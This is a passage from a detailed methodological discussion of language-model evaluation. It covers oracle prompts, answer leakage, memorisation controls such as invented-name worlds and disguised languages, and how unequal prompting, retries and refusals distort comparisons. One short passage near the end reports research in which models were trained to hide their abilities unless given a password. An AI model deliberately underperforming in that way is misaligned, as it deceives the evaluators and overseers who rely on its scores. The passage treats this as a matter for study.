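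The researchers suggest that a model makes better use of text it has seen before. But a Llama model had checked that each document from the training text was sufficient to give the expected answer, and the paper describes no such check for the TriviaQA documents. Pythia had also practised the task on documents from its training text, so it may have been better at using that kind of document. Applying the same check to both sets would show how much of the 7.7-point difference remains. Whatever the cause, an evaluator who used only TriviaQA's own gold documents would have set the upper bound too low.

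### When extra text lowers the score

*Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin et al., 2023) is the best-known evidence that models can overlook correct information when it is placed among other text. It tested models on 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google. GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 56.1% correctly with no documents and 88.3% with only the paragraph that contained the answer. The study then placed that paragraph among 19 others that covered similar subjects but did not contain the answer.

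| Position of the right paragraph among 20 | Correct (%) |
|---|---|
| 1st | 75.8 |
| 5th | 57.2 |
| 10th | 53.8 |
| 15th | 55.4 |
| 20th | 63.2 |

With the paragraph in the tenth position, the model did worse than with no documents at all. The oracle score was still the highest here because the oracle prompt contained only one short paragraph. Many oracle prompts are much longer. If a question requires 15 articles or several large code files, the oracle run may have the same problem.

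SWE-bench shows the effect in code. Raising the limit on retrieved text from 13,000 to 50,000 tokens increased the average share of the oracle files in the prompt from 30% to 51%, but the share of problems Claude 2 solved fell from 1.96% to 1.22%.

Gold passages can lower a model's score even without irrelevant passages around them. *RAGGED* (Hsia, Shaikh et al., 2024) tested models on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions. Claude Haiku and Llama 3 70B scored lower with only the gold passages than with no passages, and they began to produce gibberish as the number of passages grew. This looks like a fault in how the models handled the prompt, but an evaluator who saw only the average scores could easily conclude, wrongly, that the models could not understand the passages.

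More recent models have similar problems. *Retrieval-Infused Reasoning Sandbox* (2026), from ByteDance and the research group M-A-P, uses questions based on theoretical papers published between 2023 and 2025. The models answer each question in four settings:

- with the question alone
- with a list of the concepts needed to solve it
- with the documents that explain those concepts
- with those documents and others on related topics that don't help

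The researchers tested leading models of late 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, and some did worse with the full set of documents than with the question alone. The researchers suggest that the documents disrupt the models' shift from answering from memory to reasoning from evidence.

Shortening long inputs could also be partly responsible. When a text exceeded 30,000 characters, its middle was removed. If this limit applied to all of a question's documents together, adding unhelpful documents could have pushed the necessary passages into the removed middle. The score would then have fallen because the information was missing, not because the model was distracted.

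### Information the model does not use

Some models in the sandbox named the right concepts but, instead of applying them as procedures, fell back on plausible-sounding general rules of thumb that led to wrong answers. Supplying a theorem does not help much if the model repeats it and then solves the problem some other way.

The oracle scores in the concepts setting are also low partly because of how the question writers chose the questions. They normally kept a question only if a test model failed it three times without the concepts and then, in three attempts with them, succeeded at least once and failed at least once. They edited or discarded questions that the model always solved with the concepts, which made the benchmark harder.

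Models may also use what they learned in training instead of what the prompt supplies. In the SciCode problems, for example, three leading models used the textbook form of a method although the problem specified a different one. A simple test is to change the supplied fact and see whether the answer changes. Suppose the oracle prompt for the 60-year-old man in the creatinine example gave the top line of the formula as (150 − age) × weight. A model that applied the supplied formula would answer 90 mL/min. If it still answered 80, it would be using the formula it learned in training, and its correct answers in the ordinary oracle run would be weak evidence that it used the prompt. The model might also point out that the formula is wrong, which is the best response for a patient but has to be counted separately in this test.

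Sometimes a model uses the supplied information correctly and is still marked wrong. Liu and colleagues mention a question about which American football team Robert Griffin III plays for. The answer key lists him as a free agent, but the Wikipedia copy that supplied their documents lists him as a Baltimore Ravens player. Joren and colleagues found conflicts of this kind among the errors that models made with sufficient context, though they could not determine the cause of many other errors.

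### How leakage raises the score

The problems so far make an oracle score lower than the best the model could do, but leakage, where the prompt gives away answers, makes it too high. The score may then still be an upper bound, but not a useful one. For example, a score near 100% on prompts that state every answer doesn't show how much the model would gain from better search or from the knowledge it lacks. The two errors can also cancel out, so an oracle score that looks reasonable may combine incomplete information on some questions with leaked answers on others.

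Supplied information can make an answer easier to guess without stating it. If a hint lets a model rule out two of four options, its chance of guessing correctly rises from 25% to 50%, even though the hint doesn't contain the missing fact.

A hint can also narrow the search for a solution. Jimenez and colleagues cut the oracle files down to the lines that the reference fix changed, with 15 lines of surrounding code on each side, and Claude 2's score rose from 4.8% to 5.9%. The shorter prompt contained less distracting code, but it also showed the model where to make the change, and the experiment can't separate these effects. Adding several extracts of the same length from elsewhere in the same files could separate them, because the prompt would stay fairly short but no longer reveal the location.

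### Checking for leaked answers

The simplest check is to search the supplied text for the reference answer. This catches careless mistakes with little effort, but it misses answers that the text paraphrases or only implies. When Joren and colleagues used the same search to recognise sufficient context, it found the answer in only 76% of the contexts that people had judged sufficient. Of the contexts where it did find the answer, 13% were not sufficient.

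A model trained to judge whether a text implies a given answer did slightly better in the same comparison. Of the contexts it labelled sufficient, 94% were, but it identified only 73% of all sufficient contexts. People can catch more, but human checking costs more. For the sandbox, both the question writer and a reviewer checked that no document stated the answer word for word or let a reader directly recover it.

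These checks suit oracle information, such as a formula or a theorem, that should leave the model something to work out. They do not apply to factual questions, where the right document has to contain the answer.

Other checks change the text and measure the effect on the score. Suppose a model gets these results on 100 questions:

| Text added to the prompt | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 50 |
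| Unrelated text of the same length | 52 |
| Information written for another question on the same subject | 58 |
| The right information with its words in random order | 64 |
| The right information | 80 |

The full gain is 30 points. Two of these also appear with unrelated text, so they probably come from the longer prompt. Another six appear with information about the right subject but the wrong question, which may steer the model toward the field or a style of answer. Shuffled text adds six more, because it still contains the relevant words and a model can pick the option that shares the most words with it. The last 16 points appear only when the information is readable. They are the best estimate of what the supplied statements contributed, although they can still include leakage if a statement gives away the answer.

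The controls also have weaknesses. Unrelated text may distract the model and lower the baseline, which makes the right information look more valuable than it is. Information for a related question may contain something useful. In Hsia and colleagues' tests on Google questions, the FLAN models did better with passages that annotators had not marked as gold than with no passages. The researchers think these passages contained useful clues. An evaluator should therefore read a sample of the control texts and run enough questions to distinguish a six-point difference from chance.

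Evaluators can also supply the information without the question. On a multiple-choice test, the model then sees only the supplied text and the four options. The evaluator compares its score with the score from the options alone, since badly written options can also give away the answer. If adding the text raises the score, the text itself helps identify the correct option. KRUX's check gave each model facts from its own reasoning, so it could not rule this out for facts from a stronger model.

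The creatinine example shows how the test works for open questions. A model given the Cockcroft-Gault formula but no patient can't arrive at 80, so the formula passes. The sentence "the top line comes to 5,760 and the bottom line to 72" fails, because the model can divide one number by the other without seeing the question. A search for "80" would not have caught this. The test works less well with long documents, which may contain dozens of possible answers. Without the question, the model doesn't know which one to choose, so a document can pass even if it states the answer plainly.

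### A reference score

An evaluator can defend describing an oracle score as the result a particular model got with a particular prompt and particular information, which is a narrower claim than calling it an upper bound. GPT-3.5-Turbo's 88.3% in *Lost in the Middle* is one such reference score. The difference between it and a search system's score shows how far the system is from matching that set-up, and a better system may score higher without contradicting the narrower claim.

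An oracle run is a more useful reference if the evaluator also reports how much of the supplied information was sufficient and how the model scored with control text of the same length. Trying several forms of the same information, such as full passages, a summary and the bare facts, brings the reference closer to a true upper bound. The evaluator should pick the best form on separate questions, as with the choice of prompts.

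## Controls for memorised answers

An oracle score is hard to interpret if the model had already memorised the answers. Developers train models on much of the web, which may include a benchmark's questions or the documents they came from. Evaluators call this overlap *contamination*.

Suppose a model that had never seen a benchmark would get 40 of the 100 questions right in a direct run and 80 in an oracle run. If it had memorised the answers to 30 typical questions, it would get all 30 right in both runs. On the other 70, it would get 28 right in the direct run and 56 in the oracle run.

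| | Direct run | Oracle run | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No answers memorised | 40 | 80 | 40 |
| 30 answers memorised | 58 | 86 | 28 |

Memorisation raises the direct score and shrinks the oracle gain, although the model is no better at the subject. At least 30 of the 86 correct answers in the oracle run do not depend on the supplied text. If the text never turns a right answer into a wrong one, it fixes two thirds of the missed questions both without memorisation (40 of 60) and with it (28 of 42). That share is therefore a safer measure than the gain in points. But it stays constant only if the memorised questions are typical, and models probably memorise famous and easy ones more often.

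*Disentangling Knowledge and Reasoning in Medical Large Language Models* (Thapa, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the training data for two medical models, MedReason and m1, contained questions from benchmarks used to test medical models. The researchers removed the known overlaps and retrained the models before comparing them.

A model can also know the facts behind a question without having seen the question. *SynthWorlds* (Gu, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Musique, whose designers meant its questions to be unanswerable without the accompanying passages. Llama-3.3-70B scores over 26 out of 100 on these questions without the passages. Removing test questions from the training data would not prevent this. This is a problem when an evaluator wants to measure reading or reasoning, but not when the goal is to measure what the model knows.

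### A model with known training text

Because nanochat's training text is public, an evaluator can test how prior exposure affects an oracle run. Gu, Jedidi and Lin gave the model with 1.9 billion weights a passage from its training text that contained the answer. Its score on the Google questions rose from 19.6% to 46.8%.

Without a passage, accuracy was more than twice as high for answers found in more than 50 training documents as for answers found in one to five. With the passage, accuracy rose much less steeply as answers became more common, especially on SQuAD, a reading test based on Wikipedia. The size of an oracle gain therefore depends partly on how common the answers were in training.

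The researchers then supplied SQuAD's own passages and compared questions whose answers they had found in the training text with those whose answers they had not found. The table gives the percentage of answers that exactly matched the expected wording, followed by the percentage that another language model judged correct.

| Model size | Marking | Answer in training text | Answer not found there |
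|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 billion | Exact wording | 67.2 | 55.4 |
| 1.9 billion | Judged by a model | 73.6 | 68.8 |
| 2.2 billion | Exact wording | 72.1 | 61.0 |
| 2.2 billion | Judged by a model | 77.9 | 73.7 |

Gu, Jedidi and Lin conclude that stored knowledge helps even when the prompt contains the answer. The effect is only 4 to 5 points under the more lenient marking, and some of the larger difference under the stricter marking may come from how they sorted the questions. They counted a question as seen only if the training text contained the exact wording of the answer. Long or unusual answers are less likely to meet that condition and harder for a model to reproduce word for word.

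On the SQuAD questions with seen answers, the 1.9-billion-parameter model scored 46.5% with familiar passages from its training text and 67.2% with SQuAD's own passages. Kusuma and colleagues found the reverse with Pythia. SQuAD's writers based each question on its passage, so a close fit to the question probably mattered more here than familiarity.

### The same questions in two worlds

When seen questions are compared with unseen ones, one group may simply be harder. SynthWorlds avoids this problem by posing each question twice, once about real people and places and once about invented ones. Gu, Bhat and colleagues began with about 161,000 facts from Wikidata, a public database where a typical fact links two items, such as an actor and a birthplace. They replaced every proper name with an invented one of the same kind and kept related names consistent. For example, Toronto became Metrovale,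 so the University of Toronto became the University of Metrovale. They also shifted all dates by the same amount, so that parents remained older than their children.

A language model wrote more than 6,000 linked pages about the invented world, and the researchers then had the real names put back to create a matching collection. Writing the invented version first kept the model from adding memorised facts about the real subjects. As a check, the researchers told a model that each page described a real subject under a false name and asked it to guess which. They discarded every page whose subject it identified.

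The first of two tasks has 1,200 questions, each requiring two to four facts from different pages. One question asks who Ryan Reynolds's birth city is named after, and the answer is George Vancouver. In the invented world, the actor is Derek Veylan and the answer is Altheon Metronis. The second task has 1,000 pairs of pages, and an agent must get from one page to the other by clicking links.

The *knowledge advantage gap* is the score with real names minus the score with invented names. The table gives it for the question task, where scores out of 100 measure how closely an answer's wording matches the reference.

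| What the model received | GPT-5-mini: real | Invented | Gap | Gemini 2.0 Flash: real | Invented | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pages | 21.6 | 0.2 | 21.4 | 19.4 | 0.6 | 18.8 |
| Pages from one search | 49.8 | 24.4 | 25.4 | 37.3 | 17.2 | 20.1 |
| Search alternating with reasoning | 54.3 | 38.1 | 16.2 | 46.8 | 38.3 | 8.5 |
| All the right pages, plus distractors | 88.1 | 90.1 | −2.0 | 75.4 | 80.3 | −4.9 |

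The near-zero scores in the first row confirm that the invented names make stored facts useless. The last row is an oracle run, and comparing it with the first shows how much prior knowledge distorts the oracle gain. GPT-5-mini gained 66.5 points from the right pages in the real world and 89.9 in the invented one. The gains are much closer as shares of the points it missed without pages, at 85% and 90%.

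None of these is a direct run, because even the prompt without pages included an instruction to reason in writing. The third row shows the effect of letting the model reason, search again and continue for up to ten rounds. Without a direct run for comparison, it does not show what step-by-step reasoning adds by itself.

Part of the gap after one search comes from the search system, which found 56% of the needed pages with real names but only 45% with invented ones. It uses a language model to index the pages, so it too may benefit from familiar names. When GPT-5-mini alternated searching with reasoning, the search found 52% of the needed pages in the invented world, and the gap fell by 9 points. Gu, Bhat and colleagues infer that search quality is a main cause of the gap.

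When given all the right pages, all four models with published results did slightly better on the invented version. The researchers suggest that stored facts distract a model from the text. Scoring may also contribute, because a real place often has several names and a model loses points for using a different one from the reference. In the invented world, a model can use only the name on the page.

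In the navigation task, GPT-5-mini did better on real cases than on invented ones, even when it could read the text of the pages. With only the links, it reached the target in 50.8% of real cases and 19.8% of invented ones. With the text as well, it reached 52.3% and 30.6%. The text added almost 11 percentage points in the invented world and only 1.5 in the real one, so an evaluator who tested only real pages would have concluded that reading them hardly helps.

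The agent's written reasoning suggests why. In one case, a model wrote that Ghent is in Belgium and that its page probably links to pages about Brussels, although no page it had visited mentioned Belgium. GPT-5-mini used such outside names in 48% of its steps when it saw only links, and in 35% when it could read the text.

### Disguised languages

Changing names is not enough when the knowledge to control for is a whole language. *LingOly-TOO* (Khouja, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses 82 puzzles from the UK Linguistics Olympiad, a contest for school students. Each puzzle gives words or sentences in an unfamiliar language with translations, and the solver has to work out the rules and apply them. A model that already knows the language can answer without working out the rules.

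The researchers disguised each language by swapping its letters consistently throughout the puzzle. A careless swap would destroy the pattern the solver needs. In Turkish, for example, the ending that means "without" is *-siz* after e or i, *-suz* after o or u, *-süz* after ö or ü, and *-sız* after a or ı. The swaps must keep these vowels in their pairs, but one pair can replace another. Experts wrote such rules for every puzzle and produced up to six disguised versions of each. They also removed the languages' names.

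The best models answered about 59% of the original questions exactly right, but no model got more than 48% on the disguised ones. Average scores fell much further on puzzles in some widely spoken languages, dropping by 57 to 59 points for Japanese, Finnish and Italian.

A second test removed the examples needed to solve the puzzles. GPT-4o still got 8% of the original questions right, compared with 2% of the disguised ones. In one case, it correctly translated "A doctor went to Wales" into Welsh. *LINGOLY*, an earlier version of the benchmark, penalised memorisation by using scores without the examples as a baseline. That control is simpler, but it misses cases where a model combines the examples with what it already knows.

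Strange spelling may make the puzzles harder for anyone. Khouja and colleagues tested this with a randomised trial in which 172 people attempted either the original or the disguised version of one of six fairly easy puzzles. Those given the disguised version scored 5.7 points lower. Reasoning models lost 5.8 points on the same puzzles, so the unfamiliar spelling could explain their whole loss there. It can hardly explain a drop of almost 60 points in Japanese. If the human penalty applied throughout the benchmark, it would account for about half of the best models' 11-point drop, but six easy puzzles are too few to establish that.

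The researchers also considered whether models split the disguised text into unhelpful tokens. When they forced one model, Aya-23-35B, to read the text letter by letter, its scores did not improve. This is weak evidence against a token problem, because the model got less than 9% right even on the original puzzles and may be unused to text split this way.

To rule out memorised answers, researchers tested some models on five problems from the 2025 contest before the problems were published online. Disguising the languages in these problems lowered scores about as much as it did on older ones. This suggests that much of the models' advantage on undisguised problems comes from knowing the languages, so using new problems alone would not remove it.

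Finally, they gave four models expert guidance on how to solve two of the puzzles, and the average score on the disguised versions rose from 66% to 76%. This oracle run supplied reasoning steps instead of facts, and it shows that the models could use those steps on disguised text. They didn't give the same guidance on the original puzzles, so the result doesn't show how much of the drop on the disguised versions came from failed reasoning.

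### Removing the evidence

Search agents raise the same problem, since an agent may already suspect the answer and search only to confirm it. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) describes a test for this using BrowseComp-Plus's fixed document collection. The researchers removed every document that supported the answers and left the distractors, so a correct answer had to come from memory or a guess. They counted a question as answered correctly if at least one of four attempts succeeded.

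| Model | No search tool (%) | Search with the evidence removed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5 | 8.0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 25.5 | 2.3 |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3 | 9.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22.5 | 7.0 |
| Average of six models | 26.1 | 6.2 |

The first column shows that models could answer many of these questions without searching. In ordinary searches, more than half of the agents' queries started from information that first appeared in their own reasoning, not in a document.

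The drop between the columns is harder to interpret. The researchers argue that agents use search mainly to confirm their guesses and struggle when they find no support. But the prompt without tools told models to make their best guess and commit to it, while the default search prompt told most of them to avoid unsupported speculation. A model with a correct but unsupported guess could therefore give it without tools and withhold it with search. The distractors may also have contributed to the drop. A single irrelevant passage lowered a nanochat model's score on the Google questions from 22.6% to 19.4%.

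Another control is to ask about events that happened after the model was trained. LiveBrowseComp has 335 questions, each of which depends on an obscure fact from the 90 days before the benchmark was built. One asks about a software vulnerability disclosed in 2026. Without search, every model got less than 2% right. With search, 11 models scored between 28.0% and 43.2%, which was 14 to 36 percentage points below their scores on the older BrowseComp questions.

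The new questions do not seem harder to research than the BrowseComp questions. People who had not helped to write the new questions solved 31% of them and 30% of the BrowseComp questions, in similar amounts of time. The loss of prior knowledge therefore plausibly explains much of the drop, although the models' search tool may also cover recent, obscure pages less well.

The models' ranking also changed. GLM 5.1 led DeepSeek v3.2 by 68.0% to 51.4% on BrowseComp but trailed it by 33.9% to 37.6% on the recent questions. Comparing models on familiar questions can therefore favour a model that has memorised more over one that searches better.

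Recent questions stop working as a control once developers train on newer text, so evaluators have to keep replacing them, for example with problems from new contests. In *The IOL-AI Challenge*, Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues tested models on the unseen problems of the 2026 International Linguistics Olympiad, and members of the official jury marked the answers as they would a contestant's.

### Sorting questions by what they require

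An evaluator can also sort the questions without changing them. In *Reasoning or Knowledge*, the published version of their medical study, Thapa, Wu and colleagues (2026) divided the questions in 11 biomedical benchmarks into those that mainly need recall and those that need several steps of reasoning. A recall question might ask which element causes a certain disease in livestock. A reasoning question might describe a mechanic with sudden breathlessness, wheezing and contracted pupils, and ask for the best treatment.

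Thapa and colleagues labelled the questions using PubMedBERT, a small model for biomedical text, which they trained on questions that experts had already sorted. It matched the experts' labels on 81 of 100 new questions, while a medical expert working independently matched 79. A rule based only on word count matched 72, so the labels partly reflect length.

Only 32.8% of the questions fell into the reasoning group. HuatuoGPT-o1, a medical reasoning model, scored 56.9% on the recall questions and 44.8% on the reasoning questions, and other models showed the same pattern. This does not establish that reasoning is the weaker ability. The mechanic's case also requires the model to know which poison causes those signs and how doctors treat it. The reasoning questions may also be harder for other reasons, such as their longer case descriptions.

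Sorting questions into reasoning and recall doesn't control for memorised answers, because a model can memorise the answer to a reasoning question as easily as the answer to a recall question. The labels would be more informative if combined with an oracle run. If supplying the medical facts raised the reasoning scores as much as the recall scores, missing knowledge would be a likely cause of many errors in both groups.

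### How the disguise itself affects scores

Replacing names can make a text harder to process, and the effect depends on the replacement. *Large Language Models are In-Context Semantic Reasoners rather than Symbolic Reasoners* (2023) reports that ChatGPT reasoned less well when random strings of four to eight letters replaced relations such as "trusts" than when short labels such as "r1" did. The researchers attribute the difference to how the model split the strings into tokens.

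A more recent experiment, in *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (2026), found almost the opposite. Models worked out several steps of a game from its rules after the researchers had replaced the terms in the rules. Performance fell mildly overall. It fell least with random strings and most with ordinary dictionary words, probably because the words' usual meanings conflicted with the rules. Invented names that look natural, like those in SynthWorlds, may avoid both problems. Models scored high there when given all the right pages, which suggests that the names caused little difficulty.

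Some disguises also add a step to the task. *Don't Judge a Book by its Cover* (2026) describes logic questions rewritten in equivalent but less direct forms, which lowered scores by an average of 41 to 49%. In one rewrite, the numbers 2, 4, 6 and 8 became Venus, Mars, Jupiter and Saturn. A model has to translate the planets back into numbers before it can start, so a lower score could come from difficulty with the translation as well as from weak reasoning. One way to estimate the added difficulty is to give people both versions, as Khouja and colleagues did.

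A test with invented names cannot show how a model works on familiar material, even if the names hide the subject completely. A high score means that the model can reason from the text alone, but it may still rely on memory when it recognises the subject, as GPT-5-mini often did when navigating real pages. The 52.3% success rate with real names is therefore the better guide for an agent that browses public pages about well-known subjects, while the 30.6% rate with invented names is the better guide for one that works with a company's internal records, which are full of names the model has never seen.

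## How unequal prompting effort distorts the comparison

A model's score depends partly on how much work someone puts into the prompt. If an evaluator spends a week improving the oracle prompt and five minutes on the direct one, some of the gap between the scores will come from that difference in effort, and the evaluator may mistake that part for evidence that the model lacks knowledge.

### What "the model's own ability" means

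A language model's "own ability" can mean its score on a default prompt, its best score on any prompt, or its success rate when it attempts the task.

A default prompt takes little effort to write and resembles what an ordinary user would type. HELM, a framework for running many benchmarks, keeps its prompts fixed across models, and its designers regard prompts as part of the user's behaviour. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, object that using the same conditions for every model confuses *performance*, which is how an ability shows on a particular occasion, with *competence*, the underlying ability. They take the distinction from the linguist Noam Chomsky. In their example, Kevin can tell Ming vases from forgeries, and he still has that ability even if he fails in a badly lit room.

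An unsuitable prompt can hide an ability that a model has. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a base model that cannot reply in the format a psychological test requires, although the probabilities it assigns to the possible replies may still show the relevant competence. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) lists other reasons for such failures, including extra demands in the task and limits on computation.

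Scoring a model by its best result on any prompt allows for unequal prompting effort. Harding and Sharadin think most machine-learning researchers already take "a model can do a task" to mean that it succeeds reliably under some set of conditions. This standard suits safety testing, because a determined user will try many prompts. But it also counts prompts that supply the answer. If a user writes "Whatever I ask, output 57" and then asks for 23 + 34, the model can be right without doing the addition. The same problem arises when an oracle prompt leaks the answer.

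Harding and Sharadin therefore add the condition that the model is "trying" to do the task, meaning that doing the task is the best explanation of its output. The term doesn't assume that the model has intentions. On their account, a model can do a task if, under some conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever it tries. To test for trying, an evaluator checks that the answer changes when 23 is replaced with 24 but not when "+" is replaced with "plus". Switching to the 90 kg patient in the creatinine example should also change the answer, and it exposes a model that remembers only part of the formula.

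*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) uses this definition, but it is harder to apply than a simple score. The evaluator discards every answer that fails the test, and a high success rate among the remaining answers means little if there are few of them. For some tasks, such as translation, almost any change to the wording could matter.

In *Where MLLMs Fail and Why*, Hu, Potetz and colleagues (2026) define "intrinsic capability" as the score a model gets when the prompt supplies correct answers to the preliminary steps of a task. They tested 12 models on questions about images and videos. On the tasks they class as cognitive, accuracy was 41% unaided and 72% with those answers. By their definition, 72% is the intrinsic score, but an evaluator measuring what the models can do without help would use 41%.

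A claim about ability also needs to specify the set of inputs on which the model shows that ability, as *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) suggests. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) requires success across a whole family of problems. Even strong models failed this standard on ordering problems, although they did reasonably well up to a certain complexity.

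Which kind of score to use depends on the purpose. A company that will use one fixed prompt needs the score on that prompt, while a safety tester needs something closer to the best score. The evaluator should use the same kind of score for every run. Subtracting the score on a default direct prompt from the score on the best of 20 oracle prompts measures neither the difference between fixed prompts nor the difference between best scores.

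### When one prompt gets more work than another

Extra work on a prompt usually raises its score, so unequal tuning favours the prompt that received more. *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (Aali, Mohsin and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on seven benchmarks with five prompting methods. One was HELM's standard prompt, which does not ask for reasoning. Another put the same instruction into the format of DSPy, a program for building prompts, and a third added step-by-step reasoning to that format. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on GPQA for four of the models.

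| Model | Direct, HELM format | Direct, DSPy format | Step-by-step, DSPy format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 40.4 | 55.8 | 55.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 57.0 | 62.1 | 61.4 |
| GPT-4o | 45.5 | 41.7 | 52.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | 34.3 | 35.2 | 50.0 |

Llama's whole gain of 15.4 points came with the change of format, and reasoning added nothing, so an evaluator who compared only its first and last scores would wrongly credit reasoning with the gain. For GPT-4o, the same comparison understates the gain from reasoning, giving 7.0 points instead of 10.8. The 95% confidence intervals extend nearly 5 points either side of each score, so the smaller differences could be due to chance, but Llama's gain is much too large for that.

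Across all models and benchmarks, adding reasoning to the DSPy prompt raised the average score from 61.4% to 66.2%. Two programs that search for better instructions or worked examples barely improved on that. One of them even lowered Llama's score on MMLU-Pro from 68.5% to 56.5%, perhaps because the program had only 70 questions to learn from.

Giving two models the same prompt does not guarantee a fair comparison. With HELM's prompt, o3-mini led Claude 3.7 Sonnet on MedCalc-Bench by 34.0% to 21.0%, but with the best prompt for each model, Claude led by 35.3% to 34.7%. Claude's 0.6-point lead could easily be chance, but the 13-point gap had disappeared. This is probably because o3-mini, a reasoning model, reasoned under either prompt, while Claude did so only when asked.

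*Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points* (2026) summarises earlier work with similar results. Format changes that preserve meaning have moved models by up to eight places in a ranking, and the best prompt template for one model is often not the best for another, even in the same family. An evaluator can still equalise effort by trying the same number of candidate prompts on the same number of questions for each model and each run.

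Unequal effort can also exaggerate the gains from training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers claiming that reinforcement learning improved models' reasoning. Most of the papers reported much lower scores for the untrained models than other researchers had measured. One of the seven, *Spurious Rewards*, reported that a Qwen model scored 49% on 500 competition problems before training, compared with about 64% elsewhere. In several of the papers, the trained model scored lower than the untrained model did with a better set-up.

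That comparison is also uneven, because the untrained model was prompted well while the trained model was tested in the original way. Better prompting might have raised the trained model's score too. Chandak and colleagues could not check this because, as far as they knew, the trained models were not public. Their analysis therefore shows that the published gains are weak evidence that the training worked, but it does not show that the training failed. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) likewise found that many reported gains in mathematics may not hold up under careful re-evaluation.

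### Choosing the prompt on the test questions

Even equal tuning inflates scores if the evaluator picks the best prompt using the same questions that produce the final result. Suppose ten prompts would each score 40% in the long run. On 100 questions, each measured score has a standard error of about 4.9 points. If the errors were independent, the highest of the ten scores would on average be about 7.5 points too high. In practice, the inflation is smaller because all ten prompts are tested on the same questions, and the model tends to find the same questions hard whichever prompt is used.

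If the evaluator tried ten step-by-step prompts and only one direct prompt, picking the best result would inflate only the step-by-step score, and the inflation would look like a benefit of reasoning. Deliberately selecting prompts can distort a comparison even more. In a benchmark of six text-embedding models used for search, researchers could put any of the six in first place by choosing the prompts.

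Aali and colleagues did not let the programs that searched for prompts use the test questions. But their headline comparison uses each model's highest test score among the five methods, so some of the average gain of 6 points may come from selecting the highest score.

### Lost answers, cut-off reasoning and refusals

A model can work out the right answer and still score nothing because the scoring software cannot find it. This lowers the score of whichever run produces messier replies. Step-by-step replies may contain several numbers before the final one, so a crude program can pick the wrong number and make reasoning look less useful. A strict direct prompt can make reasoning look more useful if the software accepts only "80" and rejects "80 mL/min". Harding and Sharadin mention a case in which GPT-4 seemed to have become worse at programming after an update, when only the formatting of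 its code had changed.

A limit on reply length mainly lowers scores when the model writes out its reasoning. Suppose a limit cuts off 12 of 100 step-by-step replies, and 9 of these would have ended in the right answer. The step-by-step score falls by 9 points while the direct score stays the same. The limit can also distort the measured gain from an oracle prompt. If a supplied formula shortens the reasoning so that only 2 replies reach the limit, part of the improvement comes from more replies finishing. The evaluator can easily count the replies that stop at the limit and raise it until almost none do.

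Refusals lower the score without showing that the model lacks the ability. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen, in *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI*, recommend reporting the share of correct answers both among all questions and among those the model attempted. The two figures can lead to different conclusions:

| | Refused | Correct | Correct, all questions | Correct, attempted questions |
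|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct run | 20 | 48 | 48% | 60% |
| Oracle run | 0 | 60 | 60% | 60% |

Here the supplied text seems to add 12 points of knowledge, but it may only have made the model more likely to answer. The last column can also mislead, because refusing the hard questions inflates a model's score on the ones it answers.

When a model deliberately underperforms, its score understates its ability. *The Elicitation Game* trained models to hide abilities unless given a password, and found that further training revealed those abilities better than prompting did.

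### Unequal attempts and tools

Extra attempts raise the score if a question counts as solved after one correct answer. A model with a 30% chance of answering a question correctly has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts. If the oracle run allows five attempts and the direct run allows one, a large gain could appear even when the supplied information is useless.

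Even with equal numbers of attempts, a comparison can miss a difference in reliability. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a model that solves nine of ten tasks on all four attempts. After a change in conditions, it still solves the same nine tasks at least once each, but none of them every time. Reporting the share of tasks solved at least once and the share solved every time, along with the average, shows whether a model has lost an ability or only become less consistent.

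A model that fails every attempt may still have some chance of success. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) uses the rule that, after a large number of failed attempts with no successes, the success rate could still be as high as roughly three divided by the number of attempts.

A run with tools has an advantage over one without them, and the evaluator may not notice that tools were used. GLM-4.6V, for example, may have used Python on MedCalc-Bench. The software around the model also affects scores: on BrowseComp-Plus, changing only the search tools moved GPT-5.4's score by about 10 points. The company that hosts the model can affect results too. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of government AI institutes, warns that providers may run the same model with different limits on text length or with weights stored less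 precisely. An evaluator should therefore use the same provider and model version for all runs.

### Which failures to excuse

Some of these failures are easy to repair, so evaluators have to decide whether to count them. Guidelines from METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, divide failures into three groups.

*Spurious* failures have little to do with the model's ability and have an easy fix that works on nearly all tasks. Examples include a bug that cuts off the instructions, a refusal, and a reply in the wrong format. *Real* failures, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical idea, have no obvious fix. *Tradeoffs* have an easy fix on a particular task, but that fix might do harm elsewhere. For example, if a model runs out of room because it checks every step, telling it to check less would help on that task but could cause mistakes on others.

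The evaluator first fixes spurious failures and tries to reduce real ones on a set of development tasks. On the test tasks, the evaluator may repair a spurious failure and rerun the task, or count the task as a success, but must leave real failures alone. The evaluator either repairs failures that involve tradeoffs wherever they occur, or looks for a general fix on the development tasks and accepts the failures that remain.

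METR created this procedure to estimate what a model could do after a moderate amount of further work, without the evaluator having to do all of it. The procedure therefore measures something close to ability in the best-score sense. METR acknowledges that the estimate will be too low if some easily fixed weaknesses don't show up as specific failures, and too high if the evaluator treats real failures as spurious.

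Evaluators can easily excuse too many wrong answers, because many mistakes look trivial afterwards. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions right, and 5 of its other answers are wrong only in their format. Counting these as correct raises the score to 45. If the evaluator also excuses 10 arithmetic slips as careless, the score rises to 55, although nobody has shown that the model can avoid such slips.

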